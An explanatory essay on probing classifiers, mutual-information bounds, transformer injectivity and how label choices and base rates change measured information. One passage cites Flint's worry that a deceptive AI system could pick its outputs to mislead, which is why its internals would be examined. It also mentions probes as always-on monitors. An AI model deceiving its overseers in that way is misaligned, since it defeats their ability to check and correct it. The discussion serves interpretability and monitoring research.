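# What it means for a neural network to encode a concept: probes, information measures and the choice of alternatives

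## What a probe is and what mutual information measures

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the list it receives. This new list is the layer's activation for that input, also called a "representation", "embedding" or "hidden state" in many papers. In Llama-3-8B, a language model with 32 layers, every layer produces 4,096 numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). A person can't tell by looking at these numbers whether the sentence is in the past tense.

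Researchers use a second, much smaller model to study what a network encodes. They collect inputs, label each one by whether it has some property, and fit a classifier, called a probe, that predicts the label from the network's activation alone. The network stays fixed. The label, treated as a random variable with a value for every input, is called the concept variable. If the probe predicts well, people tend to say that the network encodes the concept.

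In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review, Belinkov (2021) traces probing to two 2015 studies that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings, which are fixed vectors for single words. The use of "probe" for linear classifiers comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which compares them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Alain and Bengio fitted a probe after each of the sixteen blocks of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, to predict what the image showed. The error on validation images fell at almost every block, from 94% after the first to 31% after the last.

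### A probing study, step by step

Two years later, *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) presented ten probing tasks for sentence encoders, which are networks that compress a sentence into one vector. The task on tense illustrates every step of the method.

The researchers took sentences of 5 to 28 words from a corpus of books and used an automatic parser to label each by the tense of its main verb, past or present, with equal numbers of both. They used 100,000 sentences to fit the probe, 10,000 to tune it and 10,000 for the final test. No target verb form appears in more than one of these sets, so a probe cannot succeed by memorising that "walked" is past. They then ran the sentences through an encoder, recorded its vectors, and fitted the probe, a small neural network, to predict tense from them. For one encoder, trained to translate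 English into French, the probe's accuracy on the test sentences was 89.5%.

Whether that score is high depends on what it is compared with, a point Belinkov makes with an invented score of 87.8. Always guessing one tense gets 50%. A classifier that sees only the length of the sentence gets 56.5%, and one that sees only which words occur gets 77.7%. Averaging ready-made word vectors, with no encoder, gets 89.1%. An encoder of the same design with random, untrained weights gets 89.2%, so training on translation added only 0.3 percentage points on this task. Conneau and colleagues explain that in 95.2% of the test sentences the main verb has the same tense as most of the other verbs, so an average over words reveals the tense.

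In another task, the probe had to tell intact sentences from ones whose two halves had been swapped, such as "I can still feel each one, but they might be only memories". The probe scored 54.8% with averaged word vectors, 68.3% with the untrained encoder and 75.4% with the translation encoder. Although 75.4% is well below 89.5%, it is much better evidence that the encoder learned something from training.

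### Linear probes and differences of means

The most common probe is linear. For an activation h and several possible labels, Alain and Bengio write it as

softmax(Wh + b),

where W is a matrix of weights, b a vector of offsets, and softmax a function that turns any list of scores into probabilities that sum to one. With only two labels this comes down to

q(present | h) = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

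The probe multiplies each number in the activation by its own weight, adds up the results, adds an offset and converts the total into a probability. It predicts "present" if the probability is above 0.5. Fitting the probe means choosing the weights w and the offset b so that the training labels get high probability. The vector w also gives a direction in activation space, which some researchers study for its own sake. For example, in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) fits probes for six moral concepts, such as care and loyalty, and measures the angles between their weight vectors.

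There is a simpler way to get a direction, with no fitting at all. Average the activations of the inputs that have the concept, average those of the inputs that lack it, and subtract:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

This is the difference-of-means direction, θ. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) use it to probe for true and false statements, taking σ(θ·h) as the probability that a statement is true. When the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, they instead use σ(θ·Σ⁻¹h), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations around their class means. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when each example with the concept is paired with one that lacks it but matches in other respects, subtraction also cancels what the two have in common.

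The directions w and θ can differ. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The concept adds 1 to the first number, and an unrelated feature of the sentence adds the same random amount n to both. Inputs with the concept then give (1 + n, n), and inputs without it give (n, n). If n has the same average in both groups, the difference of means is (1, 0), which is what the concept changes. But the best linear probe has weights proportional to (1, −1), because subtracting the second number from the first removes n. The probe weights the second number as heavily as the first, even though the second number on its own contains no information about the concept.

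*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the direction from which one best reads a concept the "filter" and the direction in which activations move when the concept changes the "pattern". The filter, which a probe learns, varies more with the data sample than the pattern, which the difference of means estimates. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fitted each probe five times on overlapping portions of the data and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine between them (1 means the same direction) was 0.82 for one language model and 0.84 for another, compared with 0.99 in both models for the difference of means.

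### Entropy, mutual information and cross-entropy

Accuracy counts correct guesses. Information theory offers a different scale, the amount of uncertainty that an activation removes. Write T for the concept variable and R for the activation, also treated as a random variable. The entropy of T is

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t),

summed over the possible labels t. It measures, in bits, how uncertain the label is before anyone looks at the activation. For a concept that is present in exactly half the inputs it is 1 bit, though the figure moves when somebody redraws the labels. The conditional entropy H(T|R) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the activation is known: compute the same sum with p(t|r) in place of p(t) for each activation r, and average over activations. Mutual information is the difference:

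I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R).

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that this is the quantity probing ought to estimate.

Suppose a concept is present in half of the inputs, so that H(T) = 1 bit, and activations fall into two equally common regions. The concept is present 90% of the time in region A and 10% of the time in region B. In either region, the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. Always picking the likelier label gives the right answer 90% of the time, but knowing the activation removes only a little over half of the uncertainty.

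With real activations nobody knows p(t|r). What a researcher has is a probe, which assigns its own probabilities q(t|r), and a set of test examples. The average of −log₂ q(t|r) over those examples, taking for t the label that each example really has, estimates the cross-entropy, H_q(T|R). Pimentel and colleagues show how it relates to the quantity of interest:

H_q(T|R) = H(T|R) + the average divergence of q from p.

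The divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence, in full) is never negative, and it is zero only when the probe's probabilities are the true ones. So cross-entropy can overstate the remaining uncertainty but never understate it, and

H(T) − H_q(T|R) ≤ I(T;R).

A probe therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, though on a finite test set this bound is only an estimate and can be too high by chance. Three probes for the two-region example show how far the bound can fall below the true value. All three choose "present" in region A and "absent" in region B, and they differ only in how much probability they put on that choice.

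| Probability on the chosen label | Accuracy | Cross-entropy (bits) | Floor under I(T;R) (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 90% | 0.637 | 0.363 |
| 0.90 | 90% | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.677 | 0.323 |

Same activations, same accuracy, three different readings. Only the probe with the right level of confidence recovers the full 0.531 bits.

One more fact about mutual information matters for everything that follows, the data-processing inequality. If T affects X, and R depends on T only by way of X, then

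I(T;R) ≤ I(T;X).

Applying any function c to R can preserve or lose information about T but cannot add any, so I(T;c(R)) ≤ I(T;R). If c mapped both regions of the example to the same number, the 0.531 bits would drop to zero, and no function could raise them above 0.531. Alain and Bengio illustrate this limit with a photograph of the savannah. Whether it shows a lion is at most one bit of information, and no layer of a network can add to what the photograph contained. So the falling error in ResNet-50 cannot reflect an increase in information about the image. In language models, the inequality applies to the activations at all tokens in a layer taken together. The activation at one token can gain information from layer to layer, because the network mixes in information from other tokens.

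### Concept probes in a 2026 study

Most early probing work was on grammar. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) want probes for abstract concepts that use little enough compute to run all the time as monitors. They start with ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They spend much of their effort on making examples that have the concept and examples that do not, which they call delineation.

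The researchers first defined each concept. They defined ambition, for example, as a character's desire to achieve a goal, higher status or result through effort, skill or courage. They then drew 30,000 short passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, and had GPT-4o write two new texts on the sentence pattern of each, one with the concept and one without. For example, GPT-4o turned a line in which a Miss Anstice wants the girls to understand something into "I aim to reach a million followers this year", which expresses ambition, and "I need the followers to see this", which does not. A prompted classifier then relabelled every text. Its accuracy on hand-labelled samples was 92% to 98%, depending on the concept. The researchers kept only pairs with opposite labels and discarded any that named the concept. This left 11,854 texts for ambition, of which they used 70% to fit the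 probes, 10% for validation and 20% for testing.

They ran the texts through seven open models of the Llama-3, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 families and fitted a linear probe at every layer. The ambition probe reached 91% accuracy on the final token's activation at layer 15 of Llama-3-8B. At layer 0, its accuracy was close to 50%, as expected, because that activation depends only on the last token. When they shuffled the training labels or fed in random tokens, accuracy fell to about 50% everywhere.

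A probe that uses the average of the layer-0 vectors of all the tokens in a text, which involves no computation by the model's later layers, already reaches 87% accuracy. For texts this short, most of the information the probe needs is in which words occur. In longer stories of 32 sentences where only two imply ambition, however, the output of the final-token probe at layer 13 rises in those two sentences and falls afterwards. This pattern disappears with running averages of the same layer's activations. Abdelwahab and colleagues also acknowledge that one language model wrote both the training and the test texts from the same prompts, so the accuracy may overstate how well the probes work.

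### The full form of an encoding claim

"Llama-3-8B encodes ambition" is shorthand, then. Written out, a claim of this kind has the following form:

> The activations at this layer carry information about this concept, relative to a partition, a reference population, a probe family and a baseline.

Whoever runs the study chooses all four. The partition assigns each case considered exactly one label. For ambition, the partition separates texts that imply ambition from texts unrelated to it. The instructions to GPT-4o ruled out texts that show the opposite of ambition, so a story about a man who wants nothing from life gets neither label.

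The reference population is the distribution of inputs over which one averages accuracy or information. In this study, it consists of passages a few sentences long that GPT-4o patterned on old books, half of which contain the concept. The probe family is the set of functions from which the probe is chosen. Abdelwahab and colleagues use linear classifiers with one weight for each of the 4,096 numbers. The baseline is the score that the probe has to beat. The ambition probe at layer 15 scores 41 percentage points above coin-flipping, but only four above the baseline that uses the average of the layer-0 vectors.

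## Why mutual information alone cannot show that a network learned a concept

A probe's test score gives a lower bound on the mutual information between a network's activations and a concept. Pimentel and colleagues proposed using this mutual information to measure how well a network encodes grammatical properties such as parts of speech, with more bits meaning better encoding. In the same paper, they proved a theorem that counts against the proposal. Under an assumption they consider mild, a network's activations hold exactly as many bits about any label as the input sentence does, whatever the network has learned.

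### Why the best probe gives the best estimate

The proposal has a practical consequence for the choice of probe, and it comes from the gap between cross-entropy and true uncertainty. A short derivation shows why that gap is a divergence. With E standing for the average over pairs of activation and label, the true uncertainty is

H(T|R) = −E[log₂ p(t|r)].

Multiplying and dividing by the probe's probabilities q inside the logarithm doesn't change its value:

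H(T|R) = −E[log₂ q(t|r)] − E[log₂ (p(t|r) / q(t|r))].

The part with q alone is the cross-entropy, and the part with the ratio is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over activations. For a single activation r it equals

KL = Σ p(t|r) log₂ (p(t|r) / q(t|r)).

This can't be negative, because an average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average:

−KL = Σ p log₂ (q/p) ≤ log₂ Σ p·(q/p) = log₂ 1 = 0.

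The lower bound H(T) − H_q(T|R) is therefore less than I(T;R) by exactly the average divergence. Neither H(T) nor I(T;R) depends on the probe, so lowering the cross-entropy reduces the divergence by the same amount, however many layers or parameters the probe has. Suppose a concept is present in half the inputs, so that H(T) is 1 bit, and that on a large test set a linear probe reaches a cross-entropy of 0.6 bits and a probe with several hidden layers reaches 0.3. The linear probe then gives a lower bound of 0.4 bits on the mutual information, and the larger probe gives 0.7. Both bounds hold, but the larger probe's is closer to the true value.

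This went against common practice, because many researchers preferred small probes for fear that a large one would learn the task by itself. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang asked whether a high score means that the activations encode linguistic structure or that the probe has just learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy. Apart from luck on a finite test set, no probe, however large, can raise the lower bound above I(T;R). If a probe has learned to predict the label from the activations, the activations contained information about the label.

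### Why activations hold as much information as the sentence

Let S be the input sentence and f the function that maps a sentence to the network's activations, one vector for each word. Assume that no two sentences have the same activations. The proof has four steps.

1. The network computes its activations from the sentence alone, so the data-processing inequality gives I(T;f(S)) ≤ I(T;S).
2. Since no two sentences share activations, every set of activations that occurs comes from exactly one sentence. There is therefore a function g that turns activations back into sentences, with g(f(s)) = s.
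3. Applying g is also processing, so I(T;g(f(S))) ≤ I(T;f(S)).
4. But g(f(S)) is just S. Step 3 therefore amounts to I(T;S) ≤ I(T;f(S)), and together with step 1 this leaves only I(T;f(S)) = I(T;S).

The function g doesn't have to be easy to compute or known to anyone, and the network doesn't have to be trained. Suppose a network replaces each sentence with a different random serial number. The serial numbers would contain as much information about grammar as the sentences do, even though someone without the list matching numbers to sentences could learn no grammar from them.

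In one probing task, the label is the tense of a sentence's main verb. A parser computed this label from the sentence, so the sentence determines it, and with equal numbers of past and present labels, the mutual information I(T;S) between tense T and sentence S is 1 bit. Any encoder that gives each sentence a different vector therefore preserves exactly 1 bit about tense, whether its weights are trained or random. On the task of detecting sentences with swapped halves, the translation encoder beat its untrained version by seven percentage points. If both encoders are one-to-one, their vectors have the same mutual information with the label, and the gap shows only that the label was easier for the probe to predict from the trained encoder's vectors.

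Pimentel and colleagues write that if probing means estimating mutual information, then looking for syntax in a sentence's vectors is "nonsensical", because the answer is known before anyone runs the experiment.

### Do transformers give every text its own activations?

The argument assumes that different sentences always produce different activations. Pimentel and colleagues defend this assumption by counting. All possible sentences over a finite vocabulary can be listed, while the possible vectors of real numbers are too many to list, so the probability that two sentences share a vector should be zero. This shows that there are enough vectors for every sentence to have its own, but a network can still give different sentences the same vector, as one that outputs zeros for every sentence does.

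There was also reason for doubt, because several components of a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, give the same output for some different inputs. Layer normalisation, for example, subtracts the average of the numbers in a vector and then rescales them, so (1, 3) and (2, 4) give the same result.

In decoder-only transformers, such as GPT-2 and Llama, the activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that these models do not merge whole texts. With probability one, two different prompts get different activations at their last token, which is what "injective" means here.

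In their proof, Nikolaou and colleagues fix two prompts and treat the squared distance between their last-token activations as a function of the network's weights. This function is real-analytic, which means roughly that a power series describes it exactly around any point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, where a random draw from a continuous distribution has probability zero of landing. So they only need to find one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different activations. They construct one in which an attention head takes the first token where the prompts differ and passes it to the last position. Random initial weights therefore give the two prompts different activations with probability one. Because there are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, the same holds for all of them at once.

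Injectivity survives any finite number of gradient descent steps, because a step cannot squeeze a region of possible weights with positive volume into a set of measure zero. The theorem requires smooth activation functions such as GELU, a limited context length, random initial weights and step sizes between 0 and 1. Someone can still deliberately build an exception, for instance by giving two vocabulary items the same embedding.

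Computers round numbers, so Nikolaou and colleagues also tested for collisions. They compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any model or layer. They counted two activations as colliding if the distance between them was below 0.000001. The smallest distance in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last. For GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, they also took the ten prompts with the closest activations, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model. They found no collisions there, or after rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also reports no collisions in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models after rounding the activations to 8 bits.

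Nikolaou and colleagues also built a working version of the function g. Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers a text from left to right, trying candidates for each token, given the tokens before it, until one reproduces the recorded activation. From the activations of GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token of 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. SIPIT needs the activations at all positions in a layer. Recovery from the last token's activation alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

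All this is compatible with components that merge different inputs. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) distinguishes two senses of "invertible". Transformers are not invertible on arbitrary inputs, because normalisation, attention and other operations aren't, but all language models are invertible on a restricted set of inputs. Normalisation may map the vectors (1, 3) and (2, 4) to the same output, but a language model starts from sequences of tokens, which produce only a sparse set of the possible vectors.

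So the assumption has now been proved, though in a different form. The theorem doesn't cover BERT, the model Pimentel and colleagues studied, which uses the words on both sides of each word. And in a decoder-only model their assumption is false as stated, because two sentences that begin alike have identical activations until they diverge. "Love" is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "love your neighbour", but a decoder-only model computes the same vector for it in both, since nothing precedes it. Such a vector identifies only the text up to and including its token.

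To the extent that a short text determines whether it expresses ambition, Llama-3-8B's representation of the final token contains the full 1 bit about ambition, and it would with random weights too. Nikolaou and colleagues present their theorem as a sound foundation for probing because it rules out missing information as the reason a probe fails. They are right about that, but the theorem also holds before training, so the presence of the information is no evidence that the network learned anything, even when a probe succeeds.

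Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, reach a similar conclusion about causal abstraction, a method that matches a network's internal states to the steps of an algorithm and checks the match by intervening on those states. When they allowed arbitrarily powerful matching functions, language models with random weights perfectly fitted an algorithm for identifying a sentence's indirect object.

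### Control functions and the gain

One might hope to rescue mutual information by subtracting a baseline. Pimentel and colleagues do this with control functions. A control function c takes an activation and throws part of its information away. The ones they use keep the identity of the word and discard its context, so that "love" yields the same output in every sentence. The gain is the information lost in the process:

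G = I(T;R) − I(T;c(R)) = H(T|c(R)) − H(T|R).

It equals I(T;R|c(R)), the information that the activation adds for someone who already has the control. By definition,

I(T;R|c(R)) = H(T|c(R)) − H(T|R, c(R)),

and since R determines c(R), knowing both is the same as knowing R, so the last term is H(T|R). By the data-processing inequality the gain is never negative.

The theorem still applies after we subtract a baseline. If activations identify their sentences and the probes are perfect, the gain equals I(T;S|W), the information that the sentence S gives about a word's part of speech T beyond what the word W itself gives. This quantity depends only on the language, such as English or Turkish, so an untrained network with unique activations would have the same gain. Pimentel and colleagues write that a perfect probe teaches us about language "and not about the actual representations".

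### Eleven languages

They ran the experiment anyway, partly to see what happens with imperfect probes. They applied multilingual BERT to hand-annotated text in eleven languages, from Basque to Urdu. The two tasks were to predict each word's part of speech and to predict dependency labels, which give the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on, such as subject or object.

The two controls were fastText, which supplies a ready-made vector for each word that is the same in every context, and a one-hot code, which is a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the word. For each estimate, the researchers trained 50 neural-network probes with randomly chosen sizes and settings and kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data. They used that probe's cross-entropy on test data to estimate the remaining uncertainty.

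For English parts of speech, the entropy H(T) is 3.61 bits. The best probe on BERT's vectors leaves 0.23 bits of uncertainty, compared with 0.39 for fastText and 0.64 for one-hot codes. BERT's estimated gain is therefore 0.16 bits over fastText, or 4.4% of the entropy, and 0.41 bits over one-hot codes. The word by itself removes most of the uncertainty. The table gives the estimates for all eleven languages, in bits.

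| Language | Parts of speech: left with BERT | Parts of speech: left with fastText | Parts of speech: gain over fastText | Dependency labels: gain over fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 | 0.13 |
| Czech | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| English | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Finnish | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.10 |
| Indonesian | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.36 |
| Korean | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
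| Marathi | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Tamil | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| Telugu | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 | 0.23 |
| Turkish | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 0.05 |
| Urdu | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

On part-of-speech labels, BERT beats fastText in only five of the eleven languages, and by less than 9% of the entropy in each of those five. Dependency labels depend more on context, and on these BERT beats fastText in every language. Its lead is still small, at most about 12%, in English, and less than 5% in five languages.

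In six languages the part-of-speech gain comes out below zero, which is impossible for the true gain. The explanation lies in the two divergences. The estimate subtracts one cross-entropy from another, and each contains its own error:

estimated G = true G + KL(control probe) − KL(BERT probe).

The estimate is negative when the divergence from the true probabilities is larger for the probe on BERT's vectors than for the probe on the control by more than the true gain. For Turkish, it must have been larger by at least 0.13 bits. Positive estimates contain the same errors, so the English figure of 0.16 could be too high or too low, and nobody can say by how much because neither divergence is known.

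In an appendix, Pimentel and colleagues add a control that shows how large such errors can get. It gives each word a fixed random vector. As long as different words get different vectors, fastText, one-hot codes and random vectors all identify the word and nothing more, so the true uncertainty about its part of speech is the same for all three. Yet the estimates for English are 0.39 bits with fastText, 0.64 with one-hot codes and 0.72 with random vectors. They differ by up to 0.33 bits, about twice the estimated gain of BERT over fastText. The estimates differ because fastText gives related words related vectors, whereas with one-hot codes or random vectors a probe can only guess at words that were not in its training data.

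So the experiment largely compares how well a probe can learn from each kind of vector with the data available. Pimentel and colleagues reach the same conclusion. They don't try to define "ease of extraction", but they recommend that future work do so.

### The rock in orbit

Flint (2021), in *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, finds the same difficulty with physical objects. Flint wants to test whether a machine is accumulating knowledge by examining its internals, since a deceptive system could choose its outputs to mislead. The example is a robot vacuum cleaner that unexpectedly comes to understand the people it lives with. One candidate definition is that a region of space accumulates knowledge when its mutual information with its surroundings grows.

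The counterexample is a rock orbiting the Earth. Photons that bounce off the Earth strike the rock and leave subatomic traces on its surface, so its mutual information with human affairs becomes enormous, but nobody would call this knowledge. A more ordinary example is a computer that uses a camera to find an object in a shipping container and stores the location in memory. The light that reaches the camera also hits the computer's case and alters it microscopically, so the case too has high mutual information with the object's location.

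Flint also tries counting only information at a higher level of description, such as the zeros and ones in a computer. By that measure, however, a computer that merely records everything it observes would have more knowledge than a person who can't recall the observations but can build models from them and act.

Some readers defended mutual information in the comments. One, duck_master, accepts that the rock knows about human affairs but makes knowledge relative to a level of abstraction. Someone who could examine the rock as a quantum object for long enough would learn about human affairs from it, while someone who could examine only its chemistry and larger fractures would not. When another commenter, TAG, asked how knowledge could ever be absent on this view, duck_master answered that knowledge as a whole can't be absent, but knowledge of a particular fact can be if the object bears no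 relation to that fact.

This answer is workable for neural networks. A coarser description of an activation is a function of it, like the control functions above, so it can lose information. It may lose less information about a given concept when the network is trained than when it is untrained, which makes comparisons between networks meaningful again. But the result depends on which description the evaluator picks.

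Other commenters doubted that the computer's case has as much mutual information as Flint supposes. One argued that the information in the case consists of minute physical differences, so it should disappear under less precise measurement, while the information in the computer's memory would not. Another compared the traces in the case to an unbreakable cipher. If someone combines a message with a random string of bits, the result carries no information about the message to anyone who doesn't know the string. The traces likewise mix the object's location with many unknown influences.

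Neither point helps much with activations. A network computes them from the input and its fixed weights, with no unknown string mixed in, and the activations for different prompts remain different even after rounding to 8 bits.

Another reply was to keep mutual information as the most basic kind of knowledge and build richer kinds on top of it. Information would count as accessible relative to a goal if having it made the object better at pursuing that goal. Flint likes this approach but objects that it requires defining a goal. Knowledge also can't simply be whatever guides action. A ship's crew that maps a coastline and then sinks with the map never acts on it, but Flint would still say that knowledge accumulated on board.

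Flint is looking for information that is ready for action. A vacuum cleaner with some videos of people is less worrying than one with a model of human psychology, even if the videos contain all the data needed to build the model. duck_master suggested that information is ready for action when its representation is simple enough to use. Flint doubts that simplicity is sufficient. Marks carved into wood to record the moon's position each night are a very simple representation, but they don't equip a reader to act in the way that a textbook on Newtonian mechanics does, even one stored as a PDF.

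## How the set of alternatives fixes the amount of information

An encoder that gives every sentence its own vector has 1 bit of mutual information with tense if half the sentences are in the past tense and half in the present. If 90% were in the past tense, the same encoder would have only 0.469 bits, because there would be less uncertainty about tense to remove. Finer labels, such as simple past and past perfect, could raise the figure again. Mutual information measures how much an activation reduces uncertainty about the label, so it depends on the possible labels and their probabilities as well as on the encoder.

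### Four pictures

A network might be shown pictures of dogs, cats, cars and lorries, all equally common. If its activation R preserves only whether each picture shows something animate, dogs and cats give one value of R, and cars and lorries give the other. How much information does R contain about the concept "dog"?

If the only alternative is a car, and both are equally common, there is 1 bit of uncertainty and R removes all of it. If the only alternative is a cat, R is the same for every picture and removes nothing. If the alternatives are all three other kinds, the label is "dog" for a quarter of the pictures, and the uncertainty at the start is

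H(T) = 0.25 log₂ 4 + 0.75 log₂ (4/3) = 0.811 bits.

Half the time R is "inanimate", which rules out a dog and leaves no uncertainty. The other half of the time it is "animate", which leaves dog and cat equally likely, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains. On average 0.5 bits remain, so R contains 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits about "dog". Finally, the question of which of the four kinds a picture shows starts with 2 bits of uncertainty, and R removes 1 of them.

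| Question | Uncertainty before (bits) | Uncertainty after (bits) | Information (bits) | Best accuracy without R | Best accuracy with R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog or car? | 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| Dog or cat? | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Dog or anything else? | 0.811 | 0.5 | 0.311 | 75% | 75% |
| Which of the four? | 2 | 1 | 1 | 25% | 50% |

In the third row, the information is positive, but knowing R doesn't improve accuracy. Someone who always answers "not a dog" is right 75% of the time. Knowing R changes the probability of a dog from 25% to 0% if R is "inanimate" or 50% if R is "animate". "Not a dog" is still at least as good a guess in both cases, so the best possible accuracy remains 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A researcher who scored the probe by accuracy would therefore conclude that this activation contains no information about dogs.

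### Merging and splitting labels

The last two rows of the table use the same pictures and differ only in their labels. The four kinds form a partition, with "dog" as one cell. Merging the other three cells into "anything else" gives a coarser partition. Splitting "dog" into breeds would give a finer one, called a refinement.

Merging labels can never raise mutual information, and splitting them can never lower it. To see why, write T for the fine label and T′ for the merged one. Anyone who knows T also knows T′, so the uncertainty about T is the uncertainty about T′ plus whatever remains once T′ is known:

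H(T) = H(T′) + H(T|T′).

The same holds for someone who has already seen the activation:

H(T|R) = H(T′|R) + H(T|T′,R).

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the chain rule:

I(T;R) = I(T′;R) + I(T;R|T′).

The first term is the information about the coarse question. The second is the information about the fine question for someone who already knows the answer to the coarse one. It can't be negative, because on average an extra fact never adds uncertainty.

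Suppose the coarse question for the four pictures is "dog or anything else?", about which R contains 0.311 bits. If the answer is "dog", only one picture is possible, so R has nothing to add. If the answer is "anything else", as it is for 75% of pictures, a cat, a car and a lorry are equally likely, and R separates the cat from the two vehicles. This separation provides 0.918 bits, the entropy of a one-third to two-thirds split. The second term is therefore 0.75 × 0.918 = 0.689 bits, and 0.311 + 0.689 = 1. If the coarse question is "animal or vehicle?" instead, the first term is 1 bit and the second is zero. The total is the same, but the coarse question's share of it depends on how that question divides the pictures.

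Dividing the alternatives more finely adds information only if the activation distinguishes the new alternatives. Suppose every kind of picture is split into two equally common varieties, such as two breeds of dog and two makes of car. R still carries 1 bit, because it doesn't distinguish the varieties. But the initial uncertainty rises from 2 bits to 3, so the share that R removes falls from a half to a third. Shares therefore depend on the labels, as bits do. R removes 38% of the uncertainty about dog or not, 50% of the uncertainty about the four kinds, and 100% of the uncertainty about animal or vehicle.

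The choice of labels can reverse a comparison between two networks. Suppose a second network's activation preserves only whether the picture shows a dog. On "dog or anything else?", its activation carries 0.811 bits and the first network's carries 0.311. On "which of the four?", the second network's activation still carries 0.811 bits, but the first network's now carries 1. We therefore can't say which network encodes more about the pictures without specifying the labels.

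### Changing the base rates

Now keep the labels "dog" and "anything else", and change the mix of pictures to 25% dogs, 5% cats and 70% vehicles. Dogs are as common as before, so the uncertainty at the start is still 0.811 bits. R is "animate" for 30% of pictures, and five out of six of those show a dog, which leaves

−(5/6) log₂ (5/6) − (1/6) log₂ (1/6) = 0.650 bits.

The remaining 70% leave no uncertainty. On average 0.3 × 0.650 = 0.195 bits remain, so the information about "dog" is 0.811 − 0.195 = 0.616 bits, almost twice what it was, even though the network has not changed. The best accuracy rises from 75% to 95%, because a dog is now the better guess given "animate".

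The information changes because the mix of non-dog pictures changes. Cats, which R confuses with dogs, used to be a third of those pictures and are now only a fifteenth. If the proportions are reversed, to 70% cats and 5% vehicles, the information drops to 0.021 bits. Dogs make up 25% of the data in all three cases, so a paper that reported only that percentage wouldn't let readers tell which figure applied.

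Balancing the data, which is common in probing, changes the population too. If dogs make up half the pictures and the other three kinds share the rest equally, R has 0.459 bits about "dog", and the best accuracy is 83% instead of 75%. Balancing is convenient because guessing then gives 50% accuracy, but the concept may appear in far fewer than half of the inputs a network receives in use.

### Labels, populations and omitted cases

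The examples so far have varied three things that are easy to confuse: how the cases are grouped under labels, how common each kind of case is, and which cases are missing. All three can change the number of bits, but a reader who disagrees with a study's choices can do more about some than others.

Readers who prefer different base rates can often recompute the result from a table showing how often each value of the activation occurs for each kind of picture. For R, "animate" occurs for 100% of dogs and cats and 0% of cars and lorries, and these percentages are enough to calculate the information for any mix of the four kinds. The table has to list the kinds separately. If a study reports only that 33% of "anything else" came out as animate, that figure depends on the study's own mix of cats and vehicles, and readers can't recompute it for a different mix. Readers can also use the table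 to merge labels.

Omitted cases are harder to deal with. If a study uses only dogs and cars, no reweighting can show how the network treats cats, because the inputs included none. The score doesn't reveal the omission either, since R has 1 bit about "dog" in this study, and so would an activation that distinguished all four kinds.

The ambition probe has this kind of gap because its data contain no texts that show the opposite of ambition. We therefore can't infer from its accuracy how it would treat such texts. The omission can also affect the difference-of-means direction, because μ⁻ is the average over whichever examples represent "not ambitious". Some experiments vary these examples on purpose.

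### Shannon's set of possible messages

In information theory, the amount of information has depended on the set of alternatives from the start. Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) set out to measure what telegraphs, telephones and television transmit. Shannon set aside the meaning of messages as irrelevant to the engineering problem and focused on the fact that the actual message is "one selected from a set of possible messages". The designer doesn't know in advance which message someone will send, so the system has to work for all of them.

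If the messages are equally likely, the amount of information in choosing one is the logarithm of their number. A teletype machine with 32 symbols can transmit log₂ 32 = 5 bits per symbol, and a counter wheel with ten positions can store log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. Adding one relay, which has two positions, to a group of relays doubles the number of states and so adds 1 bit.

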